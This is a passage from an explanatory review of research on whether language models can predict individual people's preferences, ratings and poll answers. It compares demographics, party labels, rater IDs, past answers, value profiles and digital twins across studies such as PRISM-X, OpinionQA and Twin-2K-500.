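The favourite method, written instructions, relies on stated preferences, which only weakly predicted ratings in PRISM. The participants may also be more tolerant than most users, because they had twice agreed to share personal details and ratings with AI researchers.

### Simulated participants

Testing personalised models on real people is slow and expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to play the user. PRISM-X repeated its experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the person's demographics, self-description and written preferences for AI behaviour. In one version GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations, and in the other it ranked them after holding its own conversations.

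The simulations reproduced average preferences almost perfectly, but individual rankings less accurately. The models' overall scores from simulated and human rankings correlated at 0.98 or higher. The table shows how often each method picked the participant's favourite of the four models, and roughly how often it ranked any two models in the same order as the participant. The second row is derived from the researchers' estimates of how often each model beat the others.

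| Method | Favourite correct | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25% | 50% |
| The average human ranking, for everyone | about 31% | about 59% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | about 56% |
| GPT-4o reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | about 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | about 79% |

GPT-4o had each person's profile, but when it held its own conversations, it did no better overall than giving everyone the same ranking. It did better when it read the real conversations, but those transcripts include the participant's reactions and the replies they judged, so the improvement may not have come from the profile.

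Part of the problem was a bias towards whichever model came first in the prompt. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first-placed model best 45% of the time and the last-placed model best 7% of the time. Because the researchers shuffled the order, this bias cancels out in the averages, but it still distorts the individual rankings.

Simulated users can therefore give a misleading impression of how well personalisation works. When Li and colleagues first tested their method, they used GPT-4o to play PRISM participants, and the version with ten shared patterns won 62% of comparisons with an ordinary tuned model. In PRISM-X, real participants preferred the individual model to the pooled one about 51% of the time. The earlier test covered only 76 samples from 20 users and counted ties as wins for both sides, which pushes even equally good models above 50%. Both of its models also received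 the user's profile as text, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

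## Opinion polls: demographics, ideology and a person's earlier answers

In an opinion poll, thousands of people answer the same questions, and each person answers dozens of them. Researchers can hide some of a person's answers and try to predict them from the person's group, the remaining answers, or both. PRISM doesn't allow such a clean test, because its participants wrote their own prompts. The drawback of polls is that they measure opinions on subjects such as gun laws rather than preferences between chatbot replies.

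### Matching a group and predicting a member

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset that several later studies reuse. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, with the respondents' answers and demographic details. The researchers asked whether a language model can reproduce the opinions of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

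For each question, they compared the share of a group choosing each option with the probability the model gave to that option. Their distance measure counts how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other:

alignment = 1 − (average distance moved ÷ the largest possible distance)

Suppose half of a group answers "a great deal" and half "a fair amount", on a scale with two further options, "not too much" and "not at all". A model that puts all its probability on "a great deal" is off by an average of half a step out of a possible three, so its alignment is 0.83. If it puts all its probability on "not at all", its alignment is 0.17.

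Santurkar and colleagues tested whether models could be steered to represent a particular group. They showed the model a Pew question about group membership with the answer filled in, gave it a short self-description, or told it to pretend to be a member of the group. They tried this with 22 groups on 500 contentious questions and, for each question, counted only the prompt that brought the model closest to the group's real answers. Choosing the prompt this way requires knowing those answers, so it overstates how well the models would do in practice. Even so, most models improved only modestly. They also tended to improve by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they had represented badly were still represented less well than others.

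A model can score well on this test without being able to predict what one member of the group thinks. If 60% of a group answers yes and 40% answers no, a model that gives those probabilities has a perfect alignment of 1. But if it answers for each member by drawing at random from those probabilities, it will be right only 52% of the time. A model that always answers yes has an alignment of 0.6 but is right 60% of the time, which is the best anyone can do with only the group label.

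OpenAI's text-davinci-003 behaved much like the second model. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, often the most common view among liberals and moderates. Santurkar and colleagues object that this erases the disagreement among Democrats. That is a serious fault in a simulated poll, but not in a guess about one Democrat. Simulated polls still have this problem. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that asking a model for a group's percentages generally works better than having it simulate the members one at a time, because the simulated members nearly all give the most likely answer.

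Better estimates for a group still don't distinguish between similar members. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives an example from an American nutrition survey, where a model with only demographics can't distinguish a 67-year-old white woman who eats 800 calories in a day from one who eats 2,200.

### Adding a person's earlier answers

Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, used OpinionQA to predict individuals' answers. They sampled 100 people for each of its 15 topics, treated a fifth of each person's answers as known, and had text-davinci-003 predict the rest. For each question, software selected the known answers closest to it in meaning. The looser score in the last column merges similar options, such as "very likely" and "somewhat likely".

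| Information in the prompt | Exact answer | Similar options merged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 43% | 62% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% | 65% |
| Eight most relevant earlier answers | 52% | 68% |
| Eight answers and demographics | 53% | 69% |
| Eight answers and ideology | 53% | 69% |
| Eight answers, demographics and ideology | 54% | 70% |

"Ideology" here covers both party and a self-description such as "conservative". Identity in this broad sense adds 4 points on its own, but only 2 when the model already has the person's earlier answers. The earlier answers add 9 points on their own and 7 when the model already has identity. The two sources therefore overlap somewhat, and the earlier answers add more in both cases. Each figure has a margin of error of about one point, so the differences among the last three rows could be noise.

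The choice of earlier answers also mattered. When the prompt included demographics and ideology, adding the three most relevant answers gave 53% accuracy, while adding all the known answers (up to 16) gave 51%. Irrelevant answers can mislead a model. In one case, a Black Democrat had said that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. Given only the person's demographics and ideology, the model correctly predicted that they would identify as a supporter of Black Lives Matter. When it was also given the earlier answer, it wrongly predicted "does not describe me well".

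This is a favourable test for behavioural history, because the known answers came from the same topic as the question. Someone's answers about gun shows and gun violence helped predict their view of gun safety courses. The results also vary greatly by topic:

| Topic | Nothing | Demographics and ideology | With eight earlier answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 40% | 51% | 63% |
| Gender and leadership | 50% | 45% | 59% |
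| Economic inequality | 38% | 47% | 55% |
| Automation | 44% | 49% | 48% |
| Political views | 41% | 51% | 52% |

On political views, identity raised accuracy by 10 points and the earlier answers added only one. On gender and leadership, identity lowered accuracy and the earlier answers added 14 points. Each row is based on only 100 people, but a system that relied on the overall average would not account for how much the performance of the two sources varies by subject.

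### People who match on paper

Hwang and colleagues also measured how much people with identical demographics agree. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree on everything. Typical values were around 0.4 to 0.5, so people with the same demographics still disagree a good deal.

Some of that agreement would exist without shared demographics, because most people give the same answer to many of the questions. Even two people with nothing in common would score above zero. The score for pairs with different demographics would show how much the shared profile contributes, but Hwang and colleagues don't report it.

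Their figures on ideology do allow such a comparison. They counted two people as having similar opinions if 70% of their answers matched, and found that around 80% of such pairs had different ideologies. They took this as evidence that opinions and ideology don't predict each other well. But only about 16% of all pairs shared an ideology, so a figure near 80% is roughly what we would expect if ideology made little difference. Ideology was still a good clue to political views, on which 16% of all pairs had similar opinions, compared with 38% of pairs with the same ideology. On global attitudes the share rose from 24% to 48%. Ideology was a poor clue to opinions on privacy, where the share rose only from 21% to 22%, and on automation, where it rose from 13% to 15%.

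### How much a party label contains

Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, compared party with other ways of grouping people. They used *collaborative filtering*, a method familiar from film recommendations, which learns about each person from the pattern of answers across everybody. It works in three steps:

1. The program gives every person and every question a list of 16 numbers.
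2. It multiplies a person's numbers by the question's, pair by pair, and adds up the results to predict the answer.
3. It adjusts all the numbers until the predictions fit the known answers as closely as possible.

People who give similar answers get similar numbers, whatever their demographics. A small neural network then turns a person's numbers into an input for a language model, which predicts answers that the program has not been given.

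The reported gain of 57% to 77% compares this trained system with untrained models that were given facts about the person in their prompts. A fairer comparison uses the same trained system but replaces each person's numbers with their group's average. The table shows the results for GPT-J, the most accurate of the four small models in the study.

| Numbers given to the model | Groups | Correct answers |
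|---|---|---|
| Average for the person's race | 7 | 53.3% |
| Average for their education | 7 | 53.7% |
| Average for their religion | 16 | 54.3% |
| Average for their party | 6 | 55.6% |
| Average for their party and religion combined | 96 | 56.5% |
| Average for people with similar opinions | 6 | 55.8% |
| Average for people with similar opinions | 50 | 59.9% |
| The person's own | – | 61.8% |

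A person's earlier answers predict their opinions more accurately than party does, by about 6 points. The gap between party and race is much smaller. Race, education and income each give about 53% accuracy, which suggests that most of this accuracy comes from knowing how Americans in general answer, although the paper has no row for the overall average. That 53% is also nearly what text-davinci-003 achieved in Hwang and colleagues' study with the full profile in its prompt. The two samples differ, but training on other people's answers seems to have helped about as much as a detailed profile.

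Party predicts a person's opinions almost as well as the same number of groups built from opinions. When an algorithm sorted people into six groups based on their answers, those groups predicted hidden answers only 0.2 points better than the six party categories did. With 50 groups, the algorithm's predictions were clearly better than party's.

Party also has an advantage when a person has given few earlier answers. For people new to the system, GPT-J's predictions were right 41% of the time after one known answer, 49% after five, 55% after 20 and 59% after 100. GPT-J therefore needed about 20 answers to match the party average, and one of the other models had not matched it after 100. These comparisons involve different sets of people, and the method puts short histories at a disadvantage because it fits 16 numbers to as little as one answer. A better system would start with a group average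 and rely on it less as answers accumulated, much as Hwang and colleagues suggest.

### Is party a demographic fact?

Party and ideology strongly predict people's answers to opinion polls. This is the best polling evidence that group attributes are good predictors, but only if party counts as a group attribute, like age and race, rather than as one of a person's earlier answers.

Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, tested how well demographics alone predict a person's vote and party. They used the American National Election Studies, a series of voter surveys, from 1952 to 2020. For each election they trained a model on 80% of respondents and tested it on the rest. Age, gender, race, education and income together correctly predicted 63.9% of choices between the Democratic and Republican candidates, where a coin toss would get 50%. The same five traits correctly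 predicted which of the two parties a person identified with in 63.4% of cases. Adding religion, marital status, region and other details raised both figures to about 67%.

Demographic prediction has not clearly improved either, although many people believe that American parties have sorted themselves by social group. Education has become more strongly linked to the vote, but the link between race and the vote seems to have weakened between 2012 and 2020. Race and gender have had statistically significant effects for decades, yet the best basic demographic model misclassified 34% of voters in 2020.

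When the model was also given a person's party, it generally predicted at least 90% of votes correctly from 1996 onwards. Counting party as demographic therefore raises the share of votes that identity seems to predict from under two-thirds to 90%. Predicting a vote from party is also easy, because the two questions are so similar.

Party can reasonably be treated as an identity. Political scientists have long compared party loyalty to a car buyer's attachment to a brand, in a tradition that Kim and Zilinsky trace to *The American Voter* (1960). On this view, many people acquire a party first and take their opinions from it. The opposing view is that people choose the party that fits their opinions. Both can be true of different voters, and the polls described here can't distinguish between them.

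For prediction, where party loyalty comes from matters less than the fact that age, race and income don't reveal it, so somebody has to ask the person or observe what they say. One of the steering prompts that Santurkar and colleagues used gives the model a Pew question about party together with the answer, just as it might present any other item from the person's history. It seems most accurate to treat party as one very informative earlier answer about politics. That also explains why it helps so little with questions about automation or privacy, and why it may be little help with the ordinary requests that fill most chatbot conversations.

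### Newer models and a longer record

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and a stronger model might make better use of either kind of information. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households for years. The panel repeats core surveys on subjects such as health, work, politics and personality, and also runs one-off surveys on particular topics.

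The researchers gave the models 34 background facts about each person, such as age, income bracket and household composition. They then added the person's answers from before 2023 and had the models predict later ones. When the models predicted core answers, the added answers came from the person's past one-off surveys. When they predicted one-off answers, the added answers were the person's latest core answers. Each test used 500 people, chosen to match the panel's mix of age, gender and household type, with preference for those who had answered the most questions.

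The history came in two forms. GPT-5.4 wrote a profile of up to 1,500 words summarising the person's attitudes and habits, and in some versions software added the earlier answers most relevant to the questions at hand. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

| Information about the person | Core surveys | One-off surveys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 44.5% |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Background and profile | 52.1% | 45.5% |
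| Background, profile and answers with similar wording | 52.9% | 45.1% |
| Background, profile and answers with similar meaning | 53.1% | 45.2% |

On core surveys, a person's background added about 3 points and their earlier answers another 2.4. On one-off surveys, background added almost nothing and earlier answers less than a point. Gemini did slightly better and Claude slightly worse, but the pattern was similar.

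Earlier answers helped less in Jia and colleagues' experiment than in Hwang and colleagues', probably because they were less closely related to the questions. The design excluded a person's earlier answer to the same core question, though it would often have been available, so the experiment measures how well answers on some subjects carry over to others. Jia and colleagues also never tested earlier answers without the background facts, so their figures can't be used to work out what those facts would add to a record of answers.

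They also don't report how often guessing the most common human answer would have been right, arguing that a survey company wouldn't know that answer before asking the question. That is reasonable for their purpose, but without that figure it is unclear whether 53% reflects much knowledge of individuals.

The predictions came closest to the real spread of answers on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity, and were further off on personality and on social integration and leisure. Background facts are informative about a person's household, and political and religious views tend to last, so earlier answers on those subjects stay useful. How someone feels about their social life depends more on circumstances missing from both the background facts and the earlier answers.

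The form of the question mattered even more. Yes-or-no questions were easier to predict than those with many options, and accuracy fell as people's answers became more varied. The models also did best with people who usually gave common answers and worst with people who had unusual opinions, who would gain most from personalisation. Guessing what most people say would also work well for people who usually give common answers, so high accuracy for them is weak evidence of personalisation.

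Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, make the comparison missing from the Dutch study. They started with eight of a person's earlier answers and measured how much 15 demographic fields added. Their data came from American respondents to a Pew poll on economic inequality and an international survey on national identity. For the median of eleven openly available models, adding demographics reduced the error in individual predictions by 3% on the Pew poll and 1% on the international survey. GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra, tested only on the Pew poll, gained about twice as much as the median model, which is still a small improvement.

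Once a model had eight of a person's answers, demographics added little information about that person. Poor use of demographics by the language models does not explain this, because a conventional statistical model trained on other respondents' answers to the same questions improved slightly less with demographic information than the language models did.

Demographics were far more useful for comparing groups. In the Pew data, the median model reproduced 23% of the real differences between groups from the earlier answers alone, and 42% with each person's demographics added. To see where the predicted differences came from, Wang and colleagues kept each person's answers but replaced their demographics with those of another person chosen at random. In reality, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely to own investments such as stocks outside a retirement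 account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. After the swap, the median model predicted a gap of 51 points between people *labelled* with those incomes and 2 points between people who actually had them.

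## Rating tasks: knowing the rater or knowing the rater's group

In rating tasks, people judge a text, such as how offensive a comment is, how polite an email is, or whether a chatbot conversation is safe. Developers use these ratings to test and train AI systems. Training often involves a *reward model*, which learns to predict human ratings and then scores a chatbot's replies. Liking or disliking a chatbot's reply is also closer to judging a text than to answering a poll.

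Raters often disagree. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.24 on the safety of chatbot conversations, 0.29 on offensiveness and 0.44 on politeness. A system built from only the majority's verdict on each text has no information about these disagreements.

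Group averages can hide disagreement too. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a profane Reddit comment about laws restricting women's control over their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, and the two groups had the same average. The men all found it barely or somewhat offensive. Two of the women found it not offensive at all, one somewhat offensive and one very offensive. Eight raters are too few to show how men and women differ in general, but knowing that one of these raters was a woman would not have helped to predict her rating.

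### How much a rater's background explains

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated how much of the variation in ratings comes from the text and how much from the rater's background. They fitted a regression to each of ten datasets, with a separate baseline for every text and an effect for each fact about the rater. These facts included demographics in every dataset and attitudes or habits in some. The table shows four of the results as shares of total variance.

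| Judgement | Facts about the rater | The text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 3.6% | 29.3% | 67.1% |
| Toxicity of social media posts | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |

Across the ten datasets, facts about the rater explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. The highest figure comes from a dataset that included attitudes and behaviour, so group identity alone must explain less. In a regression that also included attitudes and behaviour, the same kind of facts explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in 2012. Kim and Zilinsky found that demographics alone predict votes much less well.

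The last column combines raters' lasting habits, their reactions to particular texts, and noise, so it doesn't show how much a better predictor could explain. The regression may understate the role of identity, because it assumes that group membership shifts a person's ratings by the same amount on every text. In their 2023 study of toxic comments, Orlikowski and colleagues cite evidence that LGBTQ people tend to find attacks on their own group more toxic than other raters do. This regression would mostly miss such an effect in a broad mix of comments.

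Describing the rater to a language model has produced mixed results. Hu and Collier found that GPT-4's predictions explained 56% of the variance in one set of toxicity ratings without any facts about the raters and 53% with those facts. When such facts are informative, the models can use them. On survey questions, the best 70-billion-parameter model captured up to 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the real answers could explain.

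Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the available attributes with five fairly small models. Adding LGBTQ status and political affiliation raised the Mistral model's agreement with human toxicity ratings from 0.28 to 0.32 on a version of Cohen's kappa. On politeness, adding race cut the Llama model's agreement from 0.35 to 0.25. They conclude that one to three attributes work best and that a full profile does worse. Part of that pattern could be luck, because they report the best combination of each size. Eight attributes give 56 sets of three but only one full profile, so there are many more chances for a set of three to score well.

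Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 models and found that describing a rater's group tended to move predictions towards the real ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness. These failures could mean that groups rate texts alike, or that the models represent the differences between groups incorrectly. Training a model on real ratings helps distinguish these explanations.

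### Training on raters and on their attributes

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular person rated a particular text. They combined five existing datasets, which together contained about 148,000 ratings from 2,614 American raters, and kept the four rater attributes common to all five: age, gender, race and education.

| Task | Texts | Raters | Ratings per rater |
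|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 48 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 50 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 49 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 350 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 41 |

For each task, they trained four versions of the model. One received only the text. The others also received the rater's four attributes, an arbitrary ID number, or both. An ID such as "72" contains no information by itself, but in training it appears beside about 30 of that person's ratings (more than 200 in the safety task), so the model can associate it with how that person rates. The ID therefore gives the model a form of behavioural history, stored in its parameters instead of its prompt.

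The researchers then ran two tests. One used the same raters as in training but new texts. The other used new raters, although its texts may have appeared in training with other people's ratings.

| Information about the rater | New texts, known raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Four attributes | Somewhat better than text alone | About the same as text alone |
| ID | Much better than text alone | About the same as text alone |
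| Both | About the same as ID alone | About the same as text alone |

This order held for all five tasks. The scores were moderate, between roughly 0.2 and 0.5 on macro F1, where 1 is perfect. This measure gives each point on the rating scale equal weight, so a model can't score well just by predicting the most common rating. In the offensiveness task, one rating is so common that the model trained on text alone mostly learned to predict it, and scored slightly below an untrained model.

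With known raters, adding attributes to an ID barely improved the model's predictions. IDs also brought those predictions closest to the real spread of ratings on texts that divided people. With new raters, an ID could not help because the model had never seen it. Attributes also failed, which is more surprising. If women in their fifties rate emails differently from men in their twenties, a model trained on hundreds of people should be able to apply that pattern to someone new.

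### When a profile identifies one person

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using attributes to recognise individuals. The offensiveness data included 17 white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree, so those four attributes were enough to identify him.

To test this, they compared raters with a unique combination of attributes to raters who shared one of the most common combinations. Attributes improved predictions most for raters with unique combinations and did not consistently improve them for raters with common ones. If the model had learned how groups rate, it should have done well on the common combinations, for which it had the most examples.

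The researchers acknowledge that people with rare profiles may also have had unusual experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. When only one person in a dataset has a given profile, that explanation can't be distinguished from recognition of the individual. The researchers consider recognition more likely because real IDs helped so much.

This result suggests that testing personalisation only on existing users can be misleading. A company that adds demographics to its system may see an improvement for those users and conclude that groups have different tastes, but the improvement could disappear for new customers.

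In the test on new people, the model learned from 183 raters in the offensiveness task and 86 in the safety task, which may be too few to reveal differences between groups. Attributes didn't help in the sentiment task either, where the model learned from 1,036 raters. However, that dataset recruited only people over 50, so age varied less.

### Evidence on the other side

The 2025 results agree with a 2023 study of toxic comments that used a different method. Orlikowski and colleagues gave each of 5,002 raters a separate output layer in a neural network, then added a layer shared by everyone in the same group. As a control, they shuffled raters among the groups. For women's ratings, the average score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. They used one attribute at a time, so combinations of attributes might still have helped. In the 2025 study,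 combinations added nothing to a rater's ID.

Orlikowski and colleagues discuss a conflicting result from Eve Fleisig and colleagues (2023), who found that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while IDs made them worse than predictions from text alone. The reason for the conflict is unclear, though the datasets and model designs differed. IDs may help only when each person has given many ratings. With only a few, a model may learn noise about each individual, while demographics let it pool the ratings of similar people.

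In a study of how people interpret the social meaning of language, Aiello and De Francisci Morales (2026) also report that adding demographic information to text improved results by about 6% in relative terms. That comparison can't show whether demographics would add anything once a person's own ratings are known.

Xu and colleagues built a model with several specialised parts that sends each prediction to the parts that suit the rater's profile. It outperformed rivals on several datasets where raters disagreed a lot. But both it and its closest rival had a learned code for each rater, so the result mainly shows that this design uses information about raters better. In most of the datasets, over 85% of test raters had also appeared in training.

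Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help*, looked for conditions in which demographics do help with new raters. They randomly split a large hate speech dataset 1,400 times into training and test sets that shared no comments or raters. They measured performance by AUC, the percentage chance that a model scores a hateful example above a harmless one. Demographics tended to help when raters had mostly agreed on the training comments but disagreed on the test comments. In one favourable case, adding demographics raised AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while adding shuffled demographics lowered it slightly. In an unfavourable case, demographics made no difference.

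Cai and Zafarani then built a model that first makes a prediction from the text and adjusts it for demographics mainly when that prediction is uncertain. On the hate speech data, with new raters, the better of two versions raised AUC by 0.3 points. On the offensiveness ratings that Orlikowski and colleagues also used, AUC rose by 4.2 points. The second gain is large enough to matter, but that dataset has only 262 raters, so a demographic profile could easily identify someone if the same people appeared in both training and testing. The hate speech result is safer evidence about new raters, and it suggests a real but small benefit.

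### Measuring what a description of the rater adds

An ID works only for people in the training data. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, instead put information about the rater into the prompt. They compared demographics, examples of the rater's past ratings, and a *value profile*, a short description of the rater's values that a language model writes from those ratings. A profile might mention a high tolerance for offensive language.

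They measured *usable information*, meaning how much a model's prediction error falls on held-out ratings when it receives a description of the rater. The error measure is *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual rating. A confident correct prediction has a loss near zero, and a confident wrong one has a large loss. The procedure works as follows:

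1. Divide the raters at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Divide each rater's own ratings into some that describe the person and others to predict.
3. Train one copy of a language model to predict the training raters' ratings from the text and a description of the rater.
4. Train another copy on the same ratings without the description.
5. Calculate the average log loss of both copies on the test raters, whom neither copy has seen.
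6. Subtract the loss with the description from the loss without it.

Suppose we want to predict three of a test rater's ratings, and the description of her consists of her past ratings. The losses below use base-2 logarithms, so they are in bits.

| Text and her actual rating | Probability without description | Loss | Probability with description | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude joke: not offensive | 50% | 1.00 | 80% | 0.32 |
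| Personal insult: offensive | 80% | 0.32 | 80% | 0.32 |
| Sarcastic reply: not offensive | 70% | 0.51 | 60% | 0.74 |
| Average | | 0.61 | | 0.46 |

Her past ratings contain 0.61 − 0.46 = 0.15 bits of usable information per rating. They improved the model's prediction for the joke, did not change it for the insult and made it worse for the sarcastic reply. If a value profile written from the same ratings reduced the loss by 0.11 bits, it would keep 0.11 ÷ 0.15, or about 73%, of that information.

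This measure also reflects how well-judged the uncertainty is, which accuracy does not. For the joke, a rise from 50% to 80% counts as an improvement even though a coin toss might have given the right answer. The word "usable" matters because the result depends on the model, and a better model might extract more from the same demographics.

### Past ratings, values and demographics compared

Sorensen and colleagues used six datasets, four of them large. Past ratings generally contained the most usable information, followed by value profiles and then demographics. Past ratings and value profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro both clearly improved predictions on all four large datasets, and the profiles kept more than 70% of the information in the ratings. One of the large datasets treats each moral value or duty as a rater, so the evidence about actual people comes from the other three.

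Demographics generally gave a small improvement that could be due to chance. The exception was OpinionQA, the collection of Pew polls, where demographics contained more usable information than value profiles did. The researchers attribute this to political affiliation, which the demographic profile included. If party counts as an earlier answer about politics, this result seems to favour behavioural history over group identity.

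Value profiles and demographics together generally gave the best predictions. In the study by Orlikowski and colleagues, by contrast, adding demographic attributes to a rater's ID did not improve predictions. The number of ratings available for each person may explain the difference. Each ID represented about 30 ratings or more, while Sorensen and colleagues sometimes described a person from as few as two. Demographics can help more when there are few ratings, and they may also supply information that a written value profile leaves out.

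Of the six datasets, PRISM is the closest to the question of what people want from a chatbot. The model had to predict which of two opening replies a participant had preferred. Past ratings seemed to help here too, but the results were noisy because each participant made only a few choices, which had to be used both to describe the participant and to test the model. The ranking of the three descriptions is therefore much better established for judging offensive language than for choosing between chatbot replies.

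### Grouping raters by their values

A system can also group people without using demographics. Sorensen and colleagues had the trained model predict how someone with each of 100 candidate value profiles would rate every text. An algorithm then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that best predicted everyone's ratings when each rater was assigned to the closest one. A new rater joins the group whose profile best predicts the few ratings she has already given. Raters don't need to have rated the same texts, because the model can predict a rating for any text from any profile.

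These groups predicted ratings better than the most informative single demographic attribute did, with the same number of groups or fewer:

| Dataset | Groups based on values | Best demographic grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 2 | Country |
| Hate speech | 4 | Importance of religion |
| OpinionQA | 4 | Political ideology |

For chatbot safety, sorting raters into two groups captured 60% of the usable information in their past ratings. One group had a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other was sensitive to potential harm. A division into four groups cut across every demographic category almost evenly. A developer who compared only countries or age groups would have missed the main division among these raters.

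On OpinionQA, two groups captured 51% of the information, and four groups largely reproduced the division between liberals and conservatives without using demographics. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that six groups built from poll answers did little better than six party categories. People rating hate speech were harder to divide into a few types. The groups kept at least 20% of the information but were much less informative than a separate profile for each person.

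The comparison favours values partly because the algorithm chose the value groups to predict ratings, which isn't how countries or religions were formed. Placing someone in a value group also requires some of their ratings, so the groups summarise past behaviour and can't replace demographics for a person who has not rated anything.

### What a system can do for a newcomer

The two studies seem to disagree about new raters, but they gave their models different information. Orlikowski and colleagues gave theirs either an unfamiliar ID or demographics, neither of which included anything the person had done. Sorensen and colleagues gave their model some of the new rater's own ratings. It had learned from other people how one rating relates to another, and could apply that to the new rater.

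For a service with regular users, an ID can store a long history without taking up space in the prompt, but each new user has to wait until the developer retrains the model. Example ratings work immediately, because a chatbot could show a new user a few pairs of replies, ask which she prefers, and put her choices in the prompt. A value profile loses some information but lets her read and correct the system's description of her, which may matter to the PRISM-X participants who preferred methods they could control.

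Before a new user has made any choices, the system has only the prediction it makes for everyone and perhaps her demographics. Online shops face the same difficulty, known as the cold start problem. These studies suggest that demographics usually improve that first prediction only slightly. It is uncertain how many choices she would need to make before her history became more useful than her demographics, especially for predicting which chatbot replies she would prefer.

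## Digital twins: why a long record of a person can still predict little

Researchers have used *digital twins* to test whether hundreds of past answers predict a person's next answer much better than a few past ratings do. A digital twin is a language model that is given a long record of one real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. In the most comprehensive test so far, the twins' answers correlated only weakly with those of the people they represented. Companies already sell twins as substitutes for survey respondents, and a chatbot could use the same technique to anticipate what its user wants.

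### Five hundred answers and 164 new outcomes

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a survey of 2,058 Americans who answered about 500 questions in four waves, spending 2.4 hours on average. More than half of the questions came from personality tests. The rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, pricing and well-known errors of judgement.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions on behalf of each person. It received either no information about the person, 14 demographic facts, or the full record, which included those facts.

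| Prediction | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 with nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 with demographics | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 with the full record | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 83%. The researchers calculated the correlation across people for each outcome, so it measures how well the twins distinguish people who gave high answers from those who gave low ones. Without any information about the person, the correlation is still slightly above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.

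The full record was not significantly more accurate than demographics. It did clearly better on correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 explains only about 4% of the variance. The demographic facts also included party and ideology, so the comparison was favourable to group identity.

Peng and colleagues use an example to explain why accuracy and correlation give different results. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Digital twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of answers are off by one point per person, but only the second shows which person feels less in control. For one real outcome of this kind, the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 89% to 91%.

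The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the answers of a twin with the full record differed by 13% of the scale from those of the twin with only demographics, and by 25% from the real person's. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relied on demographic stereotypes despite having other information. That may be true, but people's answers contain random variation that no twin could match, so we would expect some of the gap between twins and people even without stereotyping.

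### The parts of an answer

A weak correlation could mean that people answer largely at random, or that the twins miss something stable about them. To find out which, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into four parts:

- The *item mean* is the average answer to the question.
- The *person signal* is a person's stable tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people across all questions.
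- The *person-by-item signal* is a person's stable departure from the average on one particular question, beyond that general tendency.
- *Noise* is the part that changes when the person answers again.

The table shows how this works for three invented answers from one person, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Question | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
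| Should employers use algorithms to hire? | 40 | +4 | +22 | −6 | 60 |
| Would you share this article? | 30 | +4 | −16 | +3 | 21 |
| Would you buy this luxury brand? | 55 | +4 | −6 | +7 | 60 |

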